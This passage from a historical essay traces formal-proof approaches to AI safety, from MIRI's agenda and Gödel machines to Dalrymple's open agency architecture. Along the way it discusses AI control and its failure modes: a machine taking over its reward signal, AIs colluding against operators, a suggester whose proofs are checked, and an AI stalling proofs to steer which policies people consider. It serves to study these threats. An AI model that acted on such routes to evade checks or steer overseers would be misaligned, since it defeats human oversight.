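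In the revision, Soares and Fallenstein moved the subject into the introduction, as the last of the four criteria, and cut this exchange. They also dropped the heading about research that "cannot" be delegated and instead called the topics "difficult to safely delegate". They replaced "It is crucial that the theory come first" with a claim about "certain theoretical insights". However, they broadened one statement. The first version said that people could hardly leave the design of correctable agents to agents with an incentive to deceive. The revised version says that nobody can safely delegate any AI problem to a highly intelligent agent with that incentive. The revised rule therefore depends less on the topic and more on whether the machine is trustworthy.

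Both versions say that machines might do much of the later work. Early smarter-than-human systems could design their "smarter, safer, more reliable" successors if people could sufficiently trust the research. People needed to solve only enough of the problem to build a minimal, reliable, generally intelligent system. The agenda called for understanding before building, but not for a complete proof of safety, and half of the understanding it called for had to wait until a system existed.

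Formal proof was a smaller part of the plan. Engineers use formal logic when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. Soares and Fallenstein thought an AI might need something similar to check a dangerous change to its own code, even if the rest of its reasoning was probabilistic. They considered formal logic a good starting point for studying how an agent can trust a smarter successor, the problem in which the Löbian obstacle arises.

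Neither reason for the delegation rule applies fully to a finished proof. A sound checker will reject an invalid proof even if a dishonest machine produced it. Yudkowsky had accepted this in an October 2013 conversation with critics, transcribed in MIRI (2014). He said that where part of a system does something like theorem proving, its designers needn't care what produces the proof, unless the source is a hostile superintelligence that can break out of its sandbox and destroy everything else. That exception matters because a checker protects people only from invalid proofs, not from anything else the prover does. The second reason for the rule also still applies in part, because somebody has to choose the theorem.

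One of the critics, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, suspected that Yudkowsky wanted a theorem prover where statistical testing would be enough. Yudkowsky replied that he did trust statistical guarantees, and that after a thousand successful draws from one barrel he would trust the next. But an AI that becomes superintelligent is no longer operating under the conditions in which people tested it, and he doubted that testing could get anyone even to 90% confidence. MIRI's leaders were already treating proof as one precaution among several. Muehlhauser compared the approach to building a Mars probe, where engineers test some parts, prove certain properties of the system and add spare hardware in case of cosmic rays.

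Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, questioned the need to build in safety from the lowest level up. He said people might not understand what goes on inside a learned vision module, but an AI that used one could probably understand its limitations and build similar modules itself. Yudkowsky had little objection to such a module if it only supplied beliefs about the world, but he objected to modules like it choosing actions, and above all to their choosing how the AI rewrites itself.

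### The question session and reviews of 2016

In October 2016 MIRI's staff answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* (2016). One person asked a joke question about proving AIs friendly, and a researcher, apparently Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, included a serious answer in his reply. He said MIRI did not generally think in terms of proving an AI friendly, because the main difficulty was design, which meant working out what properties an aligned system should have and then building a system that had them.

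Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, went further in the same session. He wasn't sure what "provable AI" would mean, and doubted that developers could "literally prove anything substantial" about how well a system would work in practice, though he expected decent statistical guarantees. Benson-Tilsen gave the example of a guarantee that a component's error rate falls towards zero under stated assumptions. This is also a theorem, but it is far weaker than a guarantee that the AI will be good, and he was unsure how useful such theorems would be.

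By the time of the session, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI had developed logical induction, a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone can prove or refute them. Benson-Tilsen pointed out, in a comment that Soares endorsed, that a reasoner using this method can trust its future self in a limited way, by believing that a claim is probably true if it will later be confident of that claim. The Löbian obstacle rules out the corresponding principle about proof. Soares called the result one step towards understanding good reasoning, but not a tool for aligning actual AI systems.

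Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked four technical advisers, including Christiano, Steinhardt and Amodei, and eight academics to assess five of MIRI's best recent results. One of its staff also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It judged the total output comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student could produce in one to three years. It had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 instead.

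MIRI had predicted this reaction, arguing that reviewers would need much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the work was good. The prediction was correct, but because it applied equally to good and bad work, it doesn't help anyone judge whether the work was good.

The result most concerned with proof did best in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had written software that allows the logic HOL to reason about a copy of itself. Their system can reason about a program that checks proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on for n levels, if one assumes that n inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sets so large that the usual axioms cannot prove they exist. The external reviewer called the work an important milestone and guessed that about 20 people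 in the world had the background to begin such a project, but noted that nobody had yet used the method on an actual self-updating program.

Two of Open Philanthropy's own reviewers admired the paper but doubted its premise. One thought people would most likely never prove strong claims about the AI systems they build and that reliability would be an empirical matter, but still considered the question open. The other expected AI systems to reason mainly by heuristics and to use logic where it helped.

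Soares traced part of the dispute to his disagreement with Christiano over how hard it would be to align an AI without a correct, principled theory of how it does its abstract reasoning. If trained systems can be made safe without such a theory, the agenda was unnecessary. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning underlies all the leading systems, so that caveat now looks like the most important sentence in the review. Despite the advisers' doubts, Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2017 with a grant of $3.75 million over three years.

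### New foundations, and giving up on them

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research. Nate Soares described it in general terms in *2018 Update* (2018) but withheld the technical details. MIRI's staff were looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting millions of numbers to reduce their errors. They wanted it to be equally general but to produce systems that people could understand and align from the start. They thought anything resembling current systems would remain too opaque, however robust engineers made it.

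Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". At ten, for example, he had been confused about infinity, as had the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he was not, because later mathematicians had worked out the concepts and passed them on. He thought people were still confused about "optimisation" and "aiming" an AI. He thought they could build a powerful AI without better concepts, since evolution had produced human intelligence without understanding anything, but would need them to control what the AI pursued.

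This continues the first half of the 2014 definition, in which people work out what the problem is. Solved puzzles were not meant to become parts of an AI, and no proof of safety was expected. Soares mentioned, though, that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling agents problem and would publish a paper soon, or "at least, eventually".

Two years later the new line of research had, in Soares's words, "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory, but he considered progress too slow given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive. Other mathematical work at MIRI continued, including Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to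 reason when perhaps none of one's hypotheses is exactly true.

The failure left MIRI without a plan for gaining the understanding it considered necessary, and its leaders were no more hopeful about anyone else's approach. At the time, AI systems were beginning to look like possible research assistants.

### Yudkowsky's argument against AI-made alignment research

If people were too slow, AI might do the research for them. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone, contains an argument against this hope. It can be set out in four steps:

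1. To end the danger, an AI must produce something that people could not have produced themselves.
2. Its output does good or harm only by way of the real world, which people understand incompletely.
3. If people can foresee every effect of an AI's plan, the AI is weaker than they are in that area.
4. No output is therefore both powerful enough to end the danger and simple enough for people to confirm that it is safe before they use it.

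A proposal for aligning AI is one such output. Researchers already disagree about one another's proposals, so they have no reliable way to judge a machine's. The problem gets worse if the machine searches for proposals that people will approve. Suppose a panel of experts wrongly approves one bad proposal in a hundred. If the AI considers 500 bad proposals, each with an independent chance of approval, the probability that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. An AI that can predict the panel's reactions could identify a bad proposal that would pass and submit only that one.

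Yudkowsky's argument goes further than the 2014 agenda, in which people could delegate the later work to systems whose research they trusted. If he is right, people can't establish that trust by inspecting the research, so they would still face the original problem of finding a reason to trust the AI.

The third step is the weakest. People often confirm things they could not have discovered themselves. Formal proof is the clearest case, because checking a proof stays easy however clever its author is. Formal proof also changes the calculation about the panel, because a sound checker never accepts an invalid proof, however many attempts are made.

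Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) for relying on mathematical proof, which they considered the most powerful tool people had for creating designs that remain safe even when an AI is actively hostile. They also argued that neural networks need not remain black boxes, because researchers could extract what a network has learned and restate it in a form that people can prove things about.

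How far this answers Yudkowsky depends on what the AI is asked to prove. Suppose it submits a program for a water pump, with a proof that the program never requests more than a certain pressure. People can read that claim and leave a million lines of proof to the checker. If the AI instead submits an essay arguing that a new training method produces honest AIs, no checker can assess it, because nobody has a formal definition of honesty. If the AI supplies a definition, people must judge whether it is right, and Yudkowsky thinks they cannot make that kind of judgement reliably against a cleverer opponent.

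The pump is also part of the real world, so the second step still applies to whatever happens outside the program. Yudkowsky had accepted proofs from untrusted sources in 2013. The remaining dispute is whether any set of claims that people can state and check would be enough to end the danger. The proposals for AI-written proofs work only if such claims would end it, or at least give people more time.

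### "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?"

By January 2024 MIRI's leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, as its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website answers "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*

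The first reason given is that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle. A proof about behaviour in the real world depends on assumptions about the world, which may be false, as the Rowhammer attack on computer memory illustrates. Muehlhauser had made a similar point in 2013 about mistaken specifications. A further reason is that even if such a proof were possible, waiting for it would probably not be worthwhile, since society is right to take some risks.

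The last reason is that the danger is far too great for proof to be the issue. Developers grow AI systems whose drives are only loosely related to what anyone intended, and on this view a superintelligence made that way would kill everyone by default. The website compares the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where discussing faulty seatbelts is of no use to the passengers.

This is a change from 2013, when MIRI said that a Friendly AI "definitely won't work" unless people prove it correct. In the new answer, MIRI does not ask for proof but still holds that people must know far more about what they are making before they make it. The argument about false assumptions applies to any claim about physical behaviour, including the claim that a bridge will stand, and engineers deal with it by stating their assumptions and allowing a margin for error. It does not apply to claims purely about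 what a program computes, so someone could accept MIRI's whole answer and still want an AI to prove that a piece of software meets its specification.

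## Early designs in which the machine supplies the proof

The idea of leaving proofs about software to an AI is older than MIRI's research agenda. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the rewrite is worth making. Until then, people had invented better algorithms and proved their usefulness themselves. He wanted to make this unnecessary by "leaving all the work including the proof search to a system".

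### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two hand-written programs. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- the initial software, including the proof searcher itself;
- whatever people know about the environment, which may be only a set of possible probability distributions;
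- the utility function, usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

It then repeats a loop:

1. The searcher generates a replacement program and tries to prove that u(switch now) > u(carry on), where u is the expected utility.
2. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite everything, including the searcher.
3. If it doesn't, it tries other proofs and other replacements.

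The machine takes the first provable improvement it finds, but it must prove that switching now is better than carrying on, which includes continuing to search. If waiting an hour would probably turn up a much better replacement, switching now has the lower expected utility, and the machine cannot prove otherwise from true axioms. Schmidhuber's main theorem is that any switch the machine makes is better than waiting for another. Since u counts everything that happens afterwards, the same proof also covers the effects of later rewrites.

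The theorem begins "Given any formalizable utility function", so it applies equally to good and bad goals. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns the most reward by repeating a single pleasure-producing action as fast as possible, forever. It may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because thinking only slows it down. In another, an axiom adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. If people meant that signal to show that they were pleased, a proof that the machine would gain by taking over the signal wire could still be valid.

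The machine can replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better by the standards of the old one. It therefore protects whatever goal it starts with, which is half of what Yudkowsky wanted from a Friendly AI. People write the world model as axioms and the specification as a utility function, and the machine finds the proofs. Nobody has to read the proofs, because the proof searcher's instructions cannot add an invalid step. But people must determine whether the axioms are true and whether they want what the utility function rewards.

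The search would be extremely slow. The initial searcher tries many small proof-writing programs, giving each a share of time that shrinks as the program gets longer. With ten possible instructions, a program of 30 instructions has a prior probability of 10⁻³⁰, so the search could take about 10³⁰ times as long as running that program alone. The machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, but it must first use the slow one to prove that this would help.

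Some recent systems are named after the Gödel machine but don't require proof that a change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls the proof requirement impractical and describes a system that uses AI models to propose changes to its own code, then tests whether they improve performance. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which also improves its evaluators, replacing one only if the new version performs better on trusted examples. These systems can adopt improvements that nobody could prove, but performance tests give no assurance about cases they don't cover.

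### Omohundro's staged construction

A Gödel machine might spend ten years building itself faster hardware out of whatever it finds around it. Steve Omohundro, who later wrote *Provably safe systems* with Tegmark, expected such behaviour from rational systems with almost any goal, even a harmless one like winning at chess. He thought that making advanced systems safe was so subtle a problem that people would need help from AI, though that AI might itself be unsafe.

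His answer was to work in stages. Omohundro (2011), in *Design Principles for Safe AGI*, gave this plan:

1. People build limited systems, S₁, with proven safety properties, on ordinary hardware.
2. They use S₁ to design hardware that is easier to model formally, and a less restricted system, S₂, with stronger guarantees. They also use it to work out human utility functions, a social contract for AIs and a "global immune system".
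3. They use S₂ to improve these designs and to design S₃, and so on.

In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), Omohundro compared his scaffolding strategy to building a stone arch. A finished arch is stable but a half-built one is not, so ancient builders laid the stones over a wooden frame and removed the frame afterwards.

For S₁, people must write a formal model of the processor, the machine language, the operating system and the environment in which the program runs. They must also specify the hardware and resources S₁ may use, the conditions under which it must shut down, and the kinds of self-improvement it may attempt. Anything S₁ starts running must follow the same rules. As a fallback, S₁ shuts down if its surroundings move outside a narrow range of conditions. These rules are much easier to state than "good for people", because nearly all of them concern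 a computer. They also counter the tendencies Omohundro feared, since a system that cannot acquire resources is less dangerous even if its goals would favor acquiring them.

In Omohundro's plan, whoever creates a system also proves it safe. People prove S₁ safe, presumably with the help of existing proof tools, and S₁ constructs the proof about S₂. But S₂ has more freedom, so people need to specify what it may do in the world, and Omohundro thought they would probably need intelligent systems for this too. S₁ would model human values and forms of government as well as find proofs, and people would have to judge whether its model was right.

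The proof about S₁ doesn't help with that judgement, since a program can obey all its limits and still describe human values wrongly. Bensinger's dilemma also applies, because an S₁ limited enough to be safe may not be clever enough to describe those values correctly.

In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, Omohundro (2013) warned that proofs have limits, because a system with a motive to break its constraints would look for situations where the formal model was wrong, as attackers do in cryptography. He therefore wanted both proofs that systems will obey their constraints and systems that "want" to obey them. This second requirement brings back part of the problem of choosing good goals, which limiting S₁ seemed to postpone.

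He also cited an attack described by Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system. In it, a compiler secretly inserts a back door into Unix, and inserts the same sabotage into any new copy of the compiler. The source code of both programs looks harmless, so a proof about that code would miss the sabotage. Omohundro concluded that people need proofs at every level of a system, starting with a proof checker short enough for them to write and inspect themselves.

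### The suggester-verifier design

At MIRI, this division between a complicated prover and a simple checker became the design of an agent. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, called its parts the suggester and the verifier. At each step the agent does the following:

```
ask the suggester for an action and a proof
if the verifier accepts the proof, take that action
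otherwise, take the default action
```

The proof must show that the suggested action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The default might be "do nothing", which is "at least unlikely to destroy the world". People can then use a clever suggester without fully trusting it. If the utility function is wrong, though, a harmful action may provably have higher expected utility than doing nothing.

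To replace itself with a successor of the same design, the agent has to establish two inequalities:

value of the successor's actions ≥ value of the successor's default ≥ value of the agent's own default.

The right-hand one compares two fixed policies, and the agent may be able to prove it directly. For the left-hand one, the agent must rely on the successor's verifier accepting only true claims, and Löb's theorem prevents this if both use the same formal system. Fallenstein and Soares noted that the design becomes essentially a Gödel machine if the default is to keep using the suggester and verifier at later steps. The suggester would then have great difficulty ever proving what it needs to. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it describes the switches the machine makes but doesn't guarantee that it will make any.

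Adding an axiom that the successor's proofs are trustworthy makes the system inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrated the danger with the procrastination paradox, in which an agent's only goal is to get a button pressed, however late. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the goal is met, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. The Löbian obstacle prevents this failure, because an agent that cannot trust its successor presses the button immediately. Any way around the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

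### What Fallenstein and Kumar implemented

Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), implemented a limited form of this trust in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in the logic HOL. They used two copies of the logic, with the outer one treating the inner one as a mathematical object. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An existing theorem says that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of it. A model is an interpretation of the logic's symbols that makes its axioms true.
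2. Their software builds a model in which each inner symbol that matters has the same meaning as its outer counterpart.
3. If inner HOL proves a statement φ, then φ is true in that model, so outer HOL can conclude φ.

The second step requires a set large enough to contain everything that inner HOL refers to. HOL cannot prove that such a set exists, since it would then prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assumed a strongly inaccessible cardinal, the kind of infinite set mentioned in the reviews of their work.

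With one such assumption, the outer logic can trust the inner one but the inner one cannot pass the trust on. A technique called model polymorphism gets round this. Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let L(t) mean, roughly, that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. The current version, v₀, installs an update v only if it comes with a proof that

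for every t, L(t) implies Safe(t, v).

This proof establishes only a slightly weaker statement in the outer logic, that L(t+1) implies Safe(t, v). But installing v uses up one update, so if every permitted v is safe for t updates and people have verified the rest of v₀, then v₀ is safe for t+1. L(t+1) therefore implies Safe(t+1, v₀), and v₀ meets the same condition that it imposes on its successors. The agent can repeat this argument at every update without moving to a weaker system, whereas an agent that started at T₁₀₀ would have to step down each time. This approach requires people to accept L(t) for every t, which is a much stronger assumption than the existence of a single inaccessible cardinal.

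Fallenstein and Kumar did not build the operating system. They had formalised what counts as a valid proof, but an outside reviewer noted that they apparently had no proof-checking program inside HOL, which a self-updating system would need. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with this reviewer's overview and said that Kumar was leading a follow-up project, which had been "slow going".

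The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* lists a recommended grant of $36,750 for that project. Kumar and Fallenstein wanted to build an agent in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can construct, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. The agent would replace itself with a provably safe successor of the same design. "Safe" might mean keeping a particular robot from being destroyed.

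Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) reported, in slides with the same title as the grant, that they had formalised Botworld, designed the suggester-verifier and proved part of it correct. They had to splice the suggester into the agent's program in advance because verified methods for running new code at run time were still a research problem. The suggester's proofs also had to include a copy of Botworld, the utility function and the machinery of model polymorphism, and the processing time grew faster than the number of definitions. They estimated that building a self-improving Botworld agent would take four person-years, on top of the more than 25 already spent on the underlying tools.

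That is nearly thirty person-years for a toy robot on a grid. Kumar later said in an interview with Creighton (*The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, 2019) that his team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and had a better idea of what building a prototype agent would take.

In this design, people write the world model, the utility function and the default, and must understand all three. The suggester, which they don't need to understand, finds the proofs about particular actions. People must also prove that the verifier works and decide whether to accept axioms about enormous infinite sets. The world model was easy to write for Botworld because its rules are exact and its designers chose them. Kumar and Fallenstein considered proofs about real AI systems premature because nobody yet had clear specifications. Soares said that building practical AI out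 of theorem provers was "in no way the goal". He wanted to encourage verification researchers to make tools for systems that modify themselves.

### Changes that must carry proofs

In 2026 Nada Amin, a computer scientist at Harvard, returned to this idea through the study of programming languages. A program is "reflective" if it can inspect and modify itself. Researchers had largely moved away from the most flexible reflective languages because programs in them were hard to reason about. When a program can change the meaning of its own language as it runs, two expressions may be interchangeable only if they are identical apart from the names of their variables.

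Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposed that every such change must come with a proof. A "proposer", which may be a person, a search program or a language model, submits both, and a small trusted "gate" checks them before the change takes effect. Amin argued that this is becoming practical because proof checkers have matured and language models can now write proofs along with their suggestions. The design closely resembles the suggester and verifier. Amin's example also borrows a proof method from Kumar's work on CakeML, a verified programming language that the Botworld project used.

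The example is a stack of interpreters, each running the one below, in which a program can change the rule for applying one value to others. One proposed change makes applying a number mean multiplication, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24. The gate requires a Lean proof that the change is a conservative extension, meaning that it adds new behavior and preserves existing behavior. It accepts this change, and `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

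In this design, people write a rule for which changes to accept and a formal description of the interpreter, which takes the place of a world model. A machine can find the proofs. People must understand the rule and trust Lean, but they do not need to write a utility function. A rule that preserves old behaviour is much easier to specify than one that requires doing good, but it would also block corrections to wrong answers the interpreter already gives. A self-improving AI would often need to make such corrections, so somebody would have to write a more permissive rule.

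The gate's own rule can also change if the gate one level up approves. Amin lists the theory of this repeated reflection among the open questions.

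## The open agency architecture, 2022 to 2023

Unlike Botworld, the real world does not come with exact rules. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Dalrymple (2022) proposed that AI systems could help people write a model of the real world, find a plan within it, and prove that the plan meets a specification.

Dalrymple wanted an AI system that would help end the "acute risk period", in which somebody might build an AI that causes a catastrophe, without creating dangers worse than the existing ones. He would have preferred AIs that people could trust as virtuous moral agents, but he feared someone would build human-level AI before that research succeeded. So he did not try to encode all human values, or what humanity would endorse on reflection. He expected Soares to object that the plan avoided the central problem, and he agreed that it did, if that problem was to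 build a system humanity could happily defer to forever. He called the plan a compromise, motivated by short timelines and too little progress in theory.

### Drexler's open agencies

The name and many of the broad ideas came from Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford. LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* page credits the proposal to both him and Dalrymple, although Drexler published his own account two months after Dalrymple's post.

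Much writing about AI risk imagines a single agent that forms goals, makes plans and acts on them out of sight. Drexler (2023), in *The Open Agency Model*, suggested dividing these jobs as organisations do when they build a factory or develop a drug. Some AI models propose many different plans, and people and independent AI critics choose among them. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and deadlines. Because plans have to be in a form that other systems can act on, people have a chance to read them and can reject any that are poorly explained.

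Drexler allowed that one very capable model might fill several of these roles. He expected the arrangement to make imperfect alignment methods more effective, but it comes with no guarantee. A commenter pointed out that even mostly well-behaved parts would be under pressure to win larger budgets, so the whole system might drift away from what people wanted. Dalrymple kept the division of labour and added a formal world model, a formal specification and a proof.

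### Modelling, planning and acting

Dalrymple's main division is between learning about the world and people's wishes, using that knowledge to plan, and acting in real time. His precedent was MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it. He thought it could probably still beat GPT-4, a much more general system, at Go. But nobody had trained MuZero's model to be readable, and Dalrymple's plan requires a model that people can understand.

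The components work in roughly this order:

| Component | Task | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Agree which principles and outcomes to negotiate over | People, with suggestions from an AI service |
| Modellers | Write the formal world model | AI services; people review the result |
| Model version control | Record edits, approvals and disagreements | Ordinary software |
| Elicitors | Turn people's wishes into a formal specification | AI services; people approve the result |
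| Preference version control | Keep the specification up to date as the world model changes | Ordinary software |
| Reinforcement learning | Search for a policy, a rule for choosing actions | AI training |
| Verified simulator | Look for ways the policy could go wrong, and bound the risk | Verified program, sped up by AI |
| Bargaining solver | Choose a policy that nobody can improve on for one party without making another worse off | Ordinary software |
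| Review | Decide whether to deploy the policy | People |
| Top-level policy | Set and supervise tasks | The AI policy that passed the review |
| Task policies and state estimators | Do short tasks and interpret sensor data | Narrow AI systems |

Dalrymple later gave the example of robots that install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only from a tightly structured script. The modellers would describe roofs, tools and birds. Some would look for sequences of events that the model allows but people would find very surprising, which may mean the model is wrong. Some elicitors would look for outcomes that satisfy the specification but that people would hate. One might find that the robots can protect the birds by netting every tree in the street, and people would then add a rule about trees.

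Next, as Dalrymple explained in a comment collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, people would throw away the modelling AIs and train a new one that knows nothing about the world except what it learns from the model. People would have to understand all of that model, in the way that scientists collectively understand existing science, but they wouldn't have to understand the new AI's policy. Even for a world as simple as Go, the best policies are far beyond human understanding, so Dalrymple thought it more realistic to require people to understand the model than the policy.

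Unlike in the suggester-verifier design, AI services draft both the world model and the specification, and people are the reviewers.

### Credal sets

Dalrymple wanted the world model to use credal sets because nobody can write down one correct probability distribution for a street full of robots, let alone for the planet. A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions, used when people cannot trust any single one. "Convex" means that every weighted mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

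Suppose three candidate models of the street give the same policy a probability of 0.1%, 0.4% and 2% of seriously harming someone. With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, a mixture gives a probability of

0.1w₁ + 0.4w₂ + 2w₃ per cent,

which always lies between 0.1% and 2%. If the specification limits the risk to 1%, the checker rejects the policy, because the worst model in the set exceeds the limit. It needs to test only the three original models, since no mixture can be worse than the worst of them.

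An ordinary Bayesian would first assign each model a probability. Equal weights give a risk of about 0.83%, and the policy passes. Someone who trusted the pessimistic model a little more would reject it. With a credal set, the parties don't have to agree on weights, which is useful when they distrust one another or have no basis for choosing. Dalrymple had once thought that formal models could never prove anything about real-world effects, because a map is not the territory. He came to think that people could make good enough maps, but probably only by representing uncertainty with credal sets. Convex sets of distributions had also been central to the 2013 result on probabilistic reflection by Christiano and his colleagues at MIRI's workshop.

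If the true risk is 5% and none of the three models allows for it, the checker may approve a policy it should reject. Adding more models makes this less likely, but each addition can only make the test harder to pass. A single far-fetched model in which every policy is dangerous would block all policies, including useful ones. Dalrymple later said the approach would most likely fail by producing a system that does nothing. That would be much better than a catastrophe, but it would not end the acute risk period.

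### How an AI can speed up the checker without corrupting it

The verified simulator has to cover far too many situations to try one by one. Dalrymple proposed using branch and bound, a standard method that divides the range of situations into pieces and calculates a limit on how bad the outcome can be in each.

Suppose situations vary along a scale x from 0 to 1, the risk in each is x(1 − x), and the program must prove that the risk never exceeds 0.4. On a piece running from a to b, x is at most b and 1 − x is at most 1 − a, so the risk is at most b(1 − a). For the whole scale this bound is 1, which is too high to prove the limit, so the program has to divide the scale. Cutting it at 0.4 and 0.66 gives three pieces with bounds of 0.4, 0.396 and 0.34, which completes the proof because none of them exceeds 0.4.

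An AI can choose where to cut. Its choice affects how long the work takes, but the verified code that calculates the bounds determines whether the answer is right. If the AI chooses poorly, for example by cutting off 0.01 at a time from the left, the program must clear 61 pieces instead of three, but it reaches the same conclusion. If the limit were 0.2, no choice of cuts would make the program accept a false proof. The true risk at x = 0.5 is 0.25, so any piece containing that point has a bound of at least 0.25, and the program never clears it.

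The proof covers the actual network, including the parts no human could interpret. Dalrymple said model checking could therefore rule out behaviour that violates the specification, whether people would attribute it to deception or to a goal learned wrongly in training.

The restriction is also relevant to collusion, in which several AIs secretly cooperate against their operators. Dalrymple agreed with Yudkowsky that if only two AIs check each other, as in a debate, the chance of collusion approaches certainty as they become superintelligent. But he thought Drexler had shown how large and varied groups could make it very unlikely, and that choosing cuts would be a poor way for AIs to coordinate or gain power. I think an AI could still have some influence over which policies people get to consider, by speeding up the proofs for policies it favours and stalling on the others, even though every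 proof is valid.

### The four hypotheses

Dalrymple said the plan would work if four hypotheses were true:

1. Scientific sufficiency: people can, with AI help, build a world model accurate enough for ending the acute risk period, and a group of people can fully understand it.
2. Deontic sufficiency: people can find an understandable set of conditions that makes an existential catastrophe unlikely, and a policy can meet them using technology within reach.
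3. Feasible model checking: a verified program, sped up by AI, can prove useful bounds on a trained policy's behaviour soon enough for a sufficiently strong coalition to adopt the method.
4. Time-bounded optimisation: developers can train capable agents to work within a time limit and avoid locking in their effects.

On scientific sufficiency, Dalrymple argued that most of the necessary science already exists, so the modellers would mainly consolidate it. Engineering would require faster-than-human ingenuity, but it belongs to the planning stage. Kolly and Segerie (2023), in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, added that the model need only cover quantum chemistry and larger scales. It could leave out deeper physics because a policy that passed the check would be too cautious to interfere with risky physics experiments. They compared the model to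 a mixture of Google Earth and realistic video games, built from about two million scientific papers.

The model would be hard to build and check. No computer can simulate a whole room molecule by molecule, so the model must switch between scales, and Kolly and Segerie could not say how much of the biosphere or human society it would have to include. They knew of no previous simulation using infra-Bayesianism, the theory Dalrymple borrowed from. Large numbers of experts are supposed to check the model, but Kosoy, who co-invented the theory, estimated that only three people in the world fully understood her main series of posts on it. Dalrymple mostly needed credal sets, the simpler part of the theory, but he also wanted a new modelling language based on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics.

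The conditions in the deontic hypothesis give each possible sequence of events a score of zero or below, where zero means no violation. Dalrymple was optimistic about the hypothesis because Andrew Critch and Garrabrant had made progress on defining boundaries between an agent and its surroundings. The idea partly relies on a Markov blanket, the set of variables through which the inside and outside of something influence each other. Violence and pandemics cross the boundary of a person's body, so a rule about boundaries could forbid them. Cancer develops inside, and Dalrymple accepted that such a rule probably would not let the system cure it. He compared the approach to protecting someone's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, which takes no knowledge of music.

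Ears are an easier case, since people know what damages them. Dai questioned a harder one, a 2023 proposal by Dalrymple that the AI should not interfere with human decisions. Any AI that acts on a large scale will affect a great many decisions through side effects, and Dai could not see how a formal rule would permit these effects while forbidding propaganda. Kolly and Segerie thought a rough set of conditions might be adequate for a few weeks but risky for decades.

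More evidence supported model checking. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. Dalrymple cited proofs that, in some cases, small changes to the input of VGG16, a large image-recognition network, could not mislead it. That is a far narrower claim than one about a policy acting for days in a model of the world, and Kolly and Segerie noted that checkers for such policies worked only in simple environments. Dalrymple did not expect existing methods to scale well either. He later called the modelling framework the hard part and wanted researchers to begin there.

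Dalrymple was "pretty confident" about time limits. For example, if a narrow agent earns one point a minute for its first hour and then loses one for every minute it is still running, it does best to stop at 60 minutes. Dalrymple called this a shutdown timer, as opposed to a shutdown button, because people cannot use it to stop the agent early. The timer limits only how long the agent runs, so the specification would have to separately cover anything the agent builds in the first hour that could do damage in the second. His original post allowed the top-level policy a limit of some decades. By the following spring, the example was a week for that policy and about a minute for the narrow agents, which gives people many more chances to start again.

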